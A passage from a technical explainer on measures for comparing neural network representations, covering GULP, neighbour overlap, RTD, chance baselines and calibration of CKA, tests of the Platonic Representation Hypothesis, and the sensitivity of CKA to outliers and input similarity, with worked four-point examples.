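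Regression predicts the square and its stretched copy perfectly from each other. The asymmetry appears when one network loses information. Suppose a network keeps only the first coordinate, so that a, b, c and d are at 1, 0, −1 and 0. Predicting this network from the square gives an R² of 1, but the reverse gives 0.5, because the vertical coordinate holds half the square's variance. Predicting the stretched copy from this network gives 0.9, although the same coordinate is missing.

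An asymmetric score is useful for questions that have a direction, such as whether a model's activations contain everything in a brain recording, but it is unsuitable as a distance for clustering. Regression also overfits easily. A predictor with as many independent columns as there are inputs fits any target exactly, so the analyst must test the fitted map on new inputs or penalise large weights.

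### Predictions under a penalty

A penalty on large weights also makes the stretch matter in practice, because reading out the vertical axis takes larger weights, relative to the representation's overall size, in the stretched copy than in the square. *GULP* (Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues, 2022) builds a distance on this effect by comparing the predictions that ridge regression makes from two representations of the same inputs. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the prediction error.

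GULP first centres each representation and scales it so that the average squared length is 1. For n inputs, the matrix

P = X(XᵀX + nλI)⁻¹Xᵀ

turns any list of target values into the ridge predictions from X. The GULP distance between two networks is ‖P₁ − P₂‖, where P₁ and P₂ are their prediction matrices. With λ = 0, P is the projection matrix that captures everything invariant under invertible linear maps, and the squared distance is then a linear function of the average squared canonical correlation. With λ above 0, GULP ignores only rotations, shifts and uniform scaling. It satisfies the triangle inequality for every λ.

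After scaling, the square has a variance of 0.5 along each axis, and the stretched copy has 0.9 and 0.1. If a target follows a component with variance v, ridge regression recovers a share v/(v + λ) of it. With λ = 0.1, the results are:

| Target follows | Share recovered, square | Share recovered, stretched copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| Vertical axis | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

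The GULP distance is √(0.07² + 0.33²) ≈ 0.34. With no penalty, both networks recover everything and the distance is 0. Boix-Adserà and colleagues define GULP as the largest gap in predictions over all targets of limited size, which here is 0.33. But their formula takes the square root of the sum of squared gaps over a full set of uncorrelated targets, so in general it gives only an upper bound on the largest gap.

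Researchers tested GULP on 37 image classifiers. They assigned random labels to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, fitted a ridge regression to each network's representations and measured how much the predictions differed between networks on other pictures. For each ridge penalty λ, GULP with the same λ had the highest rank correlation with these differences, ahead of CKA, CCA and PWCCA. This is close to a check of the definition, because GULP and the average gap for random labels both depend on a sum over uncorrelated targets. When they replaced ridge regression with logistic regression, which predicts class probabilities, GULP no longer predicted how the networks would perform.

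The choice of λ changes what GULP detects, so a GULP value can't be interpreted without its λ. GULP grouped networks trained on handwritten digits mainly by the rank of their representations when λ was 0.000001, and by depth when λ was 0.01. Boix-Adserà and colleagues regard adjusting λ as useful, like changing the resolution of an image.

### Shared neighbours

The scores so far all depend on how much variance each direction has or on linear relations between units. Neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are each input's k nearest neighbours. One version, often called mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the share of an input's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks, averaged over all inputs. The Jaccard index, which Cain used, is lower than this share unless the two sets of neighbours are identical or have nothing in common.

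With k = 2 and straight-line distance, the four-point example gives:

| Input | Neighbours in the square | Neighbours in the stretched copy | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | b, d | 1 | 1 |
| b | a, c | d, and a or c (tied) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| c | b, d | b, d | 1 | 1 |
| d | a, c | b, and a or c (tied) | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.67 |

With k = 3, every other input is a neighbour, so both scores are 1 whatever the networks have learned. Therefore k has to be small compared with the number of inputs. The score that unrelated networks would get depends on both k and the number of inputs.

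Neighbour overlap doesn't change when a representation is rotated or uniformly scaled, and with straight-line distance it doesn't change under shifts either. Klabunde and colleagues note that cosine similarity is the more common choice. With cosine similarity, shifts can change the score, and the stretch in the four-point example would not affect it.

Many nonlinear changes also leave the neighbour lists unchanged. Lin and Kriegeskorte treat the graph of neighbours as the topology of a representation, a more abstract description than its geometry. Comparing neighbours helps when two networks group inputs the same way but space them differently. But neighbour overlap, like IMD, might not change if a whole cluster of animals moved from beside the plants to beside the vehicles.

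The basic score also ignores the order of the neighbours. Some variants give more weight to the nearest ones, but a score that compares only the order of shared neighbours can be high even when the lists have almost no neighbours in common. Klabunde and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to multiply this order-based score by the Jaccard score.

### Representation topology divergence

Representation topology divergence (RTD), which Barannikov and colleagues introduced in 2021, depends more on whole clusters. It applies persistent homology to two networks together and, unlike the Geometry Score and IMD, uses the fact that both received the same inputs.

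A later version, RTD-lite, looks only at clusters. It rests on the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. The lengths of these links are the thresholds at which clusters merge. If D₁ and D₂ are two networks' distance tables, min(D₁, D₂) is a combined table that keeps the smaller distance for each pair. As Wang and Hu (2026), in *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, explain, the score from the first network's side is

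tree length of D₁ − tree length of min(D₁, D₂).

This score measures how much sooner the first network's clusters would merge if the distance between two points were replaced by their distance in the second network wherever that is shorter. Analysts usually average it with the score obtained by swapping the two networks.

Suppose we divide each table in the four-point example by its largest distance. The tree lengths are then 2.12 for the square and 1.39 for both the stretched copy and the combined table. The score is 0.73 from the square's side and 0 from the other, with an average of 0.37. Without the division, the score is 0 from the square's side and 4.08 from the other. Rescaling changes both the size of the score and which side's score is nonzero. Analysts often divide by the 90th percentile of the distances instead, which Wang and Hu call a heuristic that cannot fully remove the effect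 of scale.

They also point out that RTD has no upper limit, tends to grow with the number of inputs and can depend mostly on a few pairs. Their symmetric alternative compares the combined table with one that keeps the larger distance for each pair, so it doesn't need to average two one-sided scores. A second alternative, normalized topological similarity, correlates the order in which clusters merge and gives a score between −1 and 1. The fixed range makes scores easier to compare between datasets, but using only the order discards the distances at which clusters merge.

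The survey *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023) describes experiments in which RTD between a network's current and final activations fell during training. RTD between trained networks also correlated with how often their predictions disagreed, though the survey calls for more experiments on this.

### Which coordinate changes each measure ignores

The table lists the coordinate changes that leave each measure's score the same. It includes RSA and CKA for comparison. Reordering the units doesn't change any of the scores. For measures that need centred data, the table assumes the analyst has subtracted the column means. Neighbour overlap and RSA use straight-line distances, and RTD-lite divides distances by the largest one.

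| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Shift | Any invertible linear map | Square and stretched copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | yes | no | yes | no | 2.83 (distance) |
| Normalised Procrustes similarity | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.89 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| PWCCA, weights from X | of Y only | yes | yes | of Y only | 1 |
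| Regression, R² | yes | yes | yes | of the predictor only | 1 |
| GULP, λ = 0.1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.34 (distance) |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| RTD-lite, averaged | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.37 (distance) |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.78 |
| RSA, Pearson correlation | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.32 |

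## What score to expect by chance

A measure's chance baseline is its average score for two unrelated representations. An analyst can estimate it by randomly reassigning one network's representations to different inputs and recomputing the score. This shuffling preserves each network's geometry but destroys any relation between the two networks' representations.

In the four-point example, linear CKA between the square and the stretched copy is 0.78. There are 24 ways to order the stretched copy's four inputs. In 8 of them, opposite corners of the square still match opposite corners of the stretched copy, and CKA is 0.78. In the other 16, it is 0.39. The average is 0.52, so the score expected by chance is two-thirds of the original score. Neighbour overlap with k = 2 is 0.75 for the same pair, and its chance baseline is 0.67.

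### Why unrelated representations score above zero

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) derive the baseline for a simple case. Two independent networks have d₁ and d₂ units, and the units within each network are uncorrelated and have variance 1, as they would after whitening. The true covariance between a unit in one network and a unit in the other is zero. But a covariance measured on n inputs is rarely exactly zero, and its square is 1/(n − 1) on average. The numerator of linear CKA adds up these squares over all pairs of units, so its expected value is

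E‖C‖² = d₁d₂ / (n − 1),

where C is the table of measured covariances. If there are many more inputs than units, the denominator is about √(d₁d₂), so for two layers of width d the baseline grows like d/n.

The baseline can't grow past 1, and wide layers need a fuller formula. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation from earlier work in statistics:

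chance CKA ≈ √(d₁/(d₁ + n + 1)) × √(d₂/(d₂ + n + 1)).

With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 units would have a CKA of about 0.09, two layers of 1,024 units 0.50, and two layers of 4,096 units 0.80. As the layers get wider, random points become almost equally far apart, so both centred Gram matrices approach the same matrix. Width also raises the score when the networks do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, the measured CKA can approach 1 as width increases even if the true CKA is below 1.

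Real layers are not random, and their baseline depends on how many directions they actually use. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, state the exact average of linear CKA over all shuffles as

√(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1),

where PR₁ and PR₂ are the participation ratios of the two representations, measured on the same n inputs. For the four-point example this is √(2 × 1.22)/3 ≈ 0.52, as before. Two layers of 4,096 units with participation ratios of 50 would have a baseline of only 0.05 on 1,024 inputs. Width is therefore a rough guide, although Gröger and colleagues found that the correction for chance did increase with width among pretrained vision models of the same family.

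Neighbour overlap has a different baseline. In an unrelated network, an input's k nearest neighbours are a random selection from the other n − 1 inputs. Each neighbour in the first network therefore has a probability of k/(n − 1) of also being a neighbour in the second, and the expected overlap is

k / (n − 1).

For k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01, whatever the width of the layers.

Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated representations and found that the average canonical correlation was highest when there were about as many units as inputs. Projection-weighted CCA approached its maximum in wide layers, while SVCCA hardly changed with width. RSA stayed near zero because it correlates distances after subtracting their mean.

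### The best of many layer pairs

Researchers often don't know which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 scores. Even if all of them are due to chance, the highest will usually be well above the average, and deeper models offer more chances for a high score.

Gröger and colleagues derive an upper limit on this effect. If the chance scores have mean μ, and large deviations above it are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected maximum over M pairs of layers is at most μ + 3σ√(log M). This holds even if the layers are not independent. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, they also simulated pairs of models with 2 to 128 layers of random activations, and found that the highest CKA score rose with the number of layers. The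 increase is probably smaller in a real network, because neighbouring layers resemble each other and so tend to give similar scores.

### Debiased CKA

Much of CKA's baseline comes from the diagonals of the two tables. An input's inner product with itself is large in any network, so the diagonals match even if nothing else does. Debiased CKA sets both diagonals to zero and replaces HSIC with an estimate that has no bias:

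HSICᵤ = [tr(K₀L₀) + S(K₀)S(L₀)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2S(K₀L₀)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3)).

K₀ and L₀ are the tables with zeros on the diagonal, and S adds up all the entries of a table. As in ordinary CKA, dividing the HSICᵤ of the two tables by the square root of each table's HSICᵤ with itself gives a score between −1 and 1.

Murphy and colleagues compared a random table of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 units with other random tables of 10 to 250,000 units. By the approximation above, ordinary CKA should rise from about 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. Debiased CKA stayed near zero throughout.

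They then compared two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. With ordinary CKA, the match to magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records magnetic fields outside the head, increased over the classifiers' layers, but it was just as high after they shuffled the pictures. For functional MRI, the correct order scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one. With debiased CKA, all the shuffled data scored zero. In the correct order, functional MRI scored slightly above zero and MEG showed no match. An analyst who used ordinary CKA without a shuffled control could have reported that the classifiers matched both kinds of recording.

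Noise can also make ordinary CKA misleading. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding equal noise in every direction to a language model's representations increased their ordinary CKA similarity but not their debiased CKA similarity. Based on the baseline formula, this may be because such noise raises the participation ratio.

Debiasing sets the average chance score to zero, but individual scores still vary around zero. Shi and colleagues show that the typical size of these scores is √(2/(n(n − 3))), which is 0.0014 for 1,024 inputs and 0.71 for four. In the four-point example, debiased CKA is exactly 1 for 8 of the 24 orders and −0.5 for the other 16. With four inputs, the correction forces the entries for a–c and b–d to be equal, so debiased CKA cannot detect the stretch.

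### When only some units are recorded

Recording only some of a brain's neurons causes an error in the opposite direction. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that debiased CKA is then too low on average:

measured CKA ≈ true CKA / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/q₂)).

Here q₁ and q₂ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the true participation ratios. If two brain regions represent the inputs identically with a participation ratio of 300, and the recordings include 200 neurons from each, the measured score is about 0.40 instead of 1.

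The error comes from the denominator, which multiplies each neuron's responses by themselves. Chun and colleagues leave out these products and those that pair an input with itself, as they do in their estimator of the participation ratio. In simulations with a true CKA of 1, their estimate stayed close to 1 even with few neurons.

This correction does not replace debiasing for artificial networks. When Gröger and colleagues tried it on simulated networks that shared a signal, it gave scores near the maximum, far above those from debiased CKA. The two estimates probably differ because Chun and colleagues estimate the similarity of much larger populations, in which noise that is independent in each unit averages out.

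### Calibrating any measure by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. To compare representation matrices X and Y, an analyst follows these steps:

1. Compute the observed score s between X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y at random and recompute the score. Repeat this K times.
3. Sort all K + 1 scores, including the observed one, from lowest to highest. For a significance level α, the threshold τ is the score at position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, it is the 191st of 201 scores.
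4. Compute the p-value, p = (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / (K + 1).
5. Compute the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(s_max − τ), where s_max is the highest possible score. If the result is negative, report 0.

If the two representations are unrelated, the observed score is equally likely to fall at any position in the sorted list. The probability that the calibrated score is above zero is therefore at most α, whatever the distribution of the activations.

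A calibrated score of 0 marks the upper edge of what chance produces, and 1 still marks a perfect match. For example, a raw score of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 and a raw score of about 0.29 with a threshold of 0.05 both become 0.25. In the four-point example, a third of all orders score at least 0.78, so the p-value is about 0.33 and the calibrated score is 0. Four inputs are too few to show that the two networks are related.

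When the analyst reports the highest score over many layer pairs, step 2 changes. For each shuffle, the analyst applies the same new order to every layer of the second model, recomputes all the layer-pair scores, and takes their maximum. Steps 3 to 5 then use these maxima. In the simulations with up to 128 layers, this removed the effect of depth, whereas calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum did not.

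Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles. This is fast for CKA, because the analyst computes each Gram matrix once and then only reorders it. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair. CCA and Procrustes distance need a new matrix decomposition for every shuffle.

The method assumes that any order of the inputs would be equally likely if the networks were unrelated. This assumption fails if the inputs come in groups, such as several frames from each of many videos. The analyst then has to shuffle within groups, or move whole groups together.

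### Re-testing the Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. Their main evidence was that the neighbour overlap between vision and language models, measured on images and their captions, grew with the capability of the language model. For each pair of models, they reported the highest overlap over all pairs of layers.

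Both kinds of inflation could produce such a trend, since more capable language models are usually wider and deeper. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with calibration. They used 1,024 image–text pairs from Wikipedia and compared 12 language models from three families with 17 vision models from five, for a total of 204 vision–language pairs. For each measure, they correlated the highest score over all layer pairs with the language model's capability rank.

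| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration leaves the trend in neighbour overlap almost unchanged but considerably weakens the trends in the global measures. The CKA trend falls to 0.45, so Gröger and colleagues overstate the change when they say it disappears. All 204 pairs of vision and language models scored above chance on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so the models share some global geometry. But calibration calls into question whether they share more of it as they become more capable.

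A second experiment compared language models with video encoders, and the results split in a similar way. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap increased with language model size if the video encoder was large enough.

Gröger and colleagues propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks trained on different data with different objectives converge to shared local neighbourhoods. The networks' representations become more alike in which inputs are close to each other, but not in how close those inputs are.

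The evidence for the last part is weak. It comes from RBF CKA with a very narrow kernel, which gave raw scores near 1 and calibrated scores that were mostly near 0. But with a kernel this narrow, almost every input counts as similar only to itself, so the measure might miss any agreement on local distances. With a kernel five times as wide, the calibrated scores were above zero.

Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. If two models agree on all distances, they also agree on neighbours, but they can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. They acknowledge that no one knows the true similarity between these models, so calibration can provide evidence of convergence but can't prove it. They also leave open why neighbourhoods would converge when global geometry does not.

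### Why CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree

*From Plato to Aristotle* suggests several reasons for the split. Shi and colleagues rank criteria for agreement from strongest to weakest, starting with agreement on all distances, then on the order of distances, then on neighbours. Huh and colleagues proposed the strongest kind of convergence, but their evidence concerns neighbours.

Two models could agree on the order of all distances but not on the distances themselves. For example, if one model's distances are the square roots of the other's, every neighbour list is the same, so neighbour overlap is 1, but CKA can be lower. Shi and colleagues prove that two common training objectives lead to this kind of difference in an idealised model.

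However, this does not explain the results for real vision and language models. When Shi and colleagues predicted one model's squared distances from the other's in 136 pairs of models, the best increasing curve fit barely better than a straight line. Most of the mismatch was scatter, which affects CKA according to its size relative to the overall spread of distances, but affects neighbour overlap according to how many inputs it moves into or out of each input's k nearest neighbours.

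Another possible reason is the calibration. The baseline of neighbour overlap is the same for every layer, but the baseline of CKA is higher in layers with a larger participation ratio. When an analyst calibrates a maximum over layers, the threshold is close to the highest baseline of any layer pair, and that pair may not be the one with the highest score. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10, and a large model has a best score of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.30. The calibrated scores are 0.33 and 0.21, so the large model looks less similar after calibration. If its high threshold comes from a different layer pair, the best-matching layers may still have become more alike.

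Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score over layers, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

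Their evidence is also limited because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. They had also predicted that calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum would preserve the sign of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed to −0.88.

The two papers also report different results for debiased CKA. Calibration changed its trend by 0.06 or less in the four families, whereas Gröger and colleagues report a fall from 0.65 to −0.01. The papers measure the trends differently, which may explain part of the difference. But chance scores for debiased CKA are typically around 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs, so subtracting them seems unlikely to remove a substantial trend.

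The preprocessing may matter more than any of this. Huh and colleagues limited extreme activations before scaling each vector to length 1. Omitting this step changed the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer, after subtracting the chance average, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. In this family, the evidence for local convergence therefore also depends on how the analyst treats a few large activations.

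### Other tests of convergence

Neighbour overlap between vision and language models is low in absolute terms. On 256 images, Shi and colleagues found a median overlap of 0.091 with k = 10, so the models agreed on about one neighbour in eleven. On 16,384 images, the median was 0.0085. The overlap expected by chance fell faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the measured overlap went from about 2 times chance to 14 times.

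Koepke and colleagues had reported a similar collapse in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) and concluded that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to a change of scale. With more images, each image's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the test requires finer agreement. When k, the number of neighbours compared, grows in proportion to the number of images, the overlap stays roughly stable.

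In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You and colleagues argue that the models also converge globally, in structure but not in exact distances. They count the links shared by the models' minimum spanning trees (the trees used in RTD-lite). But each tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those shared by vision and language models. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but with no established trend across model sizes.

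Some support for shared global geometry comes from work co-authored by Isola, who also helped propose the original hypothesis. Shi and colleagues describe the method as aligning image and text embeddings with a single rotation or reflection, without using known image-caption pairs. On average, 15% of the candidates ranked ahead of the correct match, compared with about 50% by chance. For CLIP, a model trained on matched images and captions, the figure was 0.06%. Debiased CKA was a better predictor of alignment quality than neighbour overlap. These results suggest that the shared global geometry is real but coarse, though they don't show that it increases with capability.

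A score above chance also doesn't show what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, argues that measures of covariation can't settle this. If an internal state responds to both horses and cows seen at a distance, covariation alone doesn't determine whether it represents horses or a broader category. Two networks could therefore score as highly similar without sharing a model of reality.

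Similarity can also change for reasons that have little to do with capability. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of networks on the same task with independent noise in their training data. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are near it in the other.

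For a simple linear network, they derived the correlation ρ between the two learned representations. Let r be the ratio of signal variance to noise variance, and α the number of training examples divided by the number of input coordinates. Then

ρ = r / (r + 1/(α − 1)) if α > 1, and ρ = αr / (r + 1/(1 − α)) if α < 1.

With equal signal and noise, ρ is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to 0 at α = 1 and rises to 0.5 at α = 2. The minimum occurs where the network has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, including the noise. Two networks trained on the same task can therefore have unrelated representations at one amount of data and similar ones at another. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks and on real classification data, and networks with more similar representations did not always perform better on new inputs. A trend that remains after calibration could therefore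 partly reflect cleaner or more plentiful training data.

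## How stable the scores are

A score far above chance can still change a lot when the model has changed little or not at all. One unusual input can push CKA close to 0 or 1, and a single direction that holds most of the variance can hide large differences in other directions. Scores also depend on which inputs the analyst chooses and, when an analysis uses only part of a layer, on which units.

### One distant input

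Suppose X is a representation matrix with centred columns, and a copy of X differs only in the row for one input, x₁, which has moved a distance t. But as t grows, the distance between x₁ and the other inputs dominates the copy's geometry. After centring, the copy's Gram matrix approaches t²uuᵀ, where u is a vector with entry 1 − 1/n for x₁ and −1/n for each of the other n − 1 inputs.

Linear CKA is the cosine between this matrix and K = XXᵀ. It depends on three quantities:

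1. The products of matching entries add up to t²uᵀKu, which equals t²‖x₁‖² because every row of K adds up to zero.
2. The norm of t²uuᵀ is t²(1 − 1/n).
3. The norm of K is nm/√PR, where m is the average squared length of the rows of X and PR is the participation ratio.

Dividing the first quantity by the product of the other two cancels t² and gives

CKA → (‖x₁‖² / m) × √PR / (n − 1).

This is a special case of a theorem that Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. If the data vary equally in all d directions, PR is about d, and for a point of typical length the limit is about √d/n. With d = 100 and n = 1,000, CKA falls to about 0.01, even though the two representations agree on 999 of the 1,000 inputs.

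If the moved point originally had typical length, the limit equals the chance baseline, which is the average CKA over all shuffles. As the point moves away, the copy's participation ratio approaches 1, so this average approaches √PR/(n − 1), where PR is the original's participation ratio. In the four-point example, moving point a from (1,0) to (10,0) in a copy of the square lowers CKA between the square and the copy from 1 to 0.55. Moving it farther brings CKA closer to √2/3 ≈ 0.47.

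If the same input is extreme in both networks, the score rises instead, because both Gram matrices approach a multiple of uuᵀ. The table gives approximate linear CKA values for normally distributed data with 1,000 inputs and 100 units. Distances moved are in multiples of a typical point's length.

| Distance moved | Identical representations, input moved in one | Unrelated representations, same input moved in both |
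|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Calibrating the scores by shuffling the inputs would not correct the last column. Both networks represent the same input as unlike the others, and shuffling removes that similarity between them.

Davari and colleagues tested CKA on the last hidden layer of a convolutional network, using 10,000 training images from CIFAR-10. Moving the representation of a single image brought CKA close to 0, but it had to move a long way. For a fixed number of units, the distance needed grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

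Extreme inputs also occur naturally. In 2021, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith found that many of the later layers in very wide or deep networks had almost the same representation according to CKA, a pattern they called block structure. They later traced it to a few dominant inputs with similar characteristics, as Davari and colleagues recount. High scores within such a block are therefore weak evidence that the layers represent the remaining inputs similarly.

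Some other measures limit the effect of a single input. RSA with Spearman correlation would barely change, because one input takes part in only 2/n of the distances and ranking them limits the effect of each. Moving a typical input far away lowers neighbour overlap by at most about 0.002 with straight-line distance, k = 10 and 1,000 inputs.

The experiments in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) seem to contradict this. When 2% of the points were perturbed strongly enough, CKA, mutual nearest neighbours and another neighbour-based measure fell almost to 0. Neighbour overlap couldn't fall that far if neighbours were ranked by straight-line distance, because the other 98% of inputs would keep nearly all their neighbours. The experiments may have used inner products to rank neighbours without first scaling the vectors to the same length, in which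 case a very long vector would count as a near neighbour of about half of all inputs. The paper recommends measures that use only the order of similarities, and derives limits for them that depend only on the share of outliers.

### Moving a whole group

The general theorem covers moving any group of inputs together. If a share ρ of the inputs stays in place and the rest move very far in one direction, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

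ρ/(1 − ρ) × ‖mean of the inputs that stay‖² / m × √PR.

In the four-point example, suppose a copy of the square has a third unit, which is t for inputs a and c and 0 for b and d. If the next layer gives this unit a weight of zero, the network's output doesn't change. But as t grows, CKA between the square and the copy falls toward 0, because the inputs that don't move, b and d, have a mean of zero. CKA is already 0.30 at t = 3 and 0.03 at t = 10.

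Davari and colleagues demonstrated the effect with 20,000 points from two cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube away from the other preserves every distance within each cube, and a flat boundary can still separate the two cubes. Linear CKA quickly dropped below 0.2, and the theorem's limit for this arrangement is about 0.11. CKA with an RBF kernel also dropped below 0.2 when the bandwidth was the median distance or half of it, but it did not change when the bandwidth was 0.2 times the median.

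Moving the representations of whole classes of CIFAR-10 images, without crossing the boundaries of a linear classifier, lowered the CKA between the original and moved representations to about 0. The same classifier was still more than 90% accurate on both sets.

### Drawing pictures with CKA

A CKA map is a grid that shows the similarity between every pair of layers in a network, and researchers often draw conclusions about architectures from its pattern. Davari and colleagues took a small convolutional network with 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it for another 30 epochs to reproduce its original outputs while making its CKA map match a chosen picture. The resulting maps recognisably showed a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword, and the networks' accuracies were between 85.3% and 85.7%.

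The same method made the first and last layers highly similar, at an accuracy of 85.4%. It also removed the pattern typical of wide networks from a ResNet-34 five times the usual width, lowering its accuracy from 93.7% to 93.2%. Minimising the similarity between all the blocks of a vision transformer lowered accuracy more, from 88.7% to 85.2%.

The training did not specify how the networks should change their representations. In a network trained to make all its layers similar, the last hidden layer moved a group of images from a single class far from the others, much as the theorem describes.

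These results compare accuracy, and two networks with equal accuracy can still make different mistakes. Training on the original outputs makes large differences less likely but doesn't rule them out. Davari and colleagues also note that many applications may never involve the transformations they studied. They urge caution especially when the analyst doesn't know or control how a model was produced, as with many downloaded models.

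### Large components can hide missing ones

The largest principal components can determine a CKA score even without outliers, because of how CKA weights components. Suppose a third network keeps the horizontal coordinate of the stretched copy but drops the vertical one, so that b and d become the same point. Its linear CKA with the stretched copy is still 0.99, and its normalised Procrustes similarity is 0.95. If a representation has only two principal components and a copy drops the smaller one, which holds a small share p of the variance, CKA falls by about p²/2 and Procrustes similarity by about p/2.

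In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) examined which components raise a similarity score first. They started with random noise and adjusted it step by step to maximise its similarity to a target dataset, which in most tests was a set of electrode recordings from one of five experiments with nonhuman primates. As they did so, they measured how well a linear decoder could recover task information, such as whether the animal was attending to colour or to motion.

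With a simplified target of two components, the noise acquired the larger component first under every measure. Maximising the angular version of Procrustes similarity added the smaller component soon after, while maximising CKA added it only once the score was already high. For one of the real recordings, CKA came close to 1 while the decoder still performed worse on the optimised noise than on the recording.

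Cloos and colleagues also looked for the score at which the decoder had covered 90% of the gap between chance and its accuracy on the recording. For a single recording, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1 across six measures. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for one recording and about 0.8 for another, so no fixed threshold separates good scores from bad ones.

The experiment used optimised noise, and trained networks might rarely match a target's large components while lacking its small ones. But the experiment shows that a high score doesn't rule out such a mismatch. Comparing CKA with Procrustes similarity is a partial check. When Cloos and colleagues optimised both together on one dataset, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA score, but CKA could be high without a high Procrustes score.

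### Similarity that comes from the inputs

Two networks can also agree because both preserve similarities already present in their inputs. If two photographs have nearly the same pixels, even a network with random weights will usually give them similar activations in its early layers. Calibration by shuffling doesn't remove this agreement either, because the agreement depends on matching the right inputs.

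Davari and colleagues compared three networks, one trained normally on CIFAR-10, one trained to memorise random labels, and one left untrained. CKA between their early layers was high, even though the filters in those layers looked very different and the layers' features were not equally useful to linear classifiers trained on them.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, treat the inputs' own similarity as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things look related. Their correction subtracts it before comparing the networks:

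1. Compute the Gram matrix K₀ of the raw inputs, such as the pixels, and the Gram matrix K of a layer.
2. Find the multiple of K₀ that fits K best. The coefficient α is the sum of the products of matching entries of K₀ and K, divided by the sum of the squared entries of K₀.
3. Subtract αK₀ from K.
4. Remove any negative eigenvalues from the result and rescale it, so that it is again a valid Gram matrix.
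5. Do the same for the other network and compute CKA between the two results.

For RSA, the correction uses tables of distances and skips step 4. Both corrected measures remain invariant to rotations and uniform scaling.

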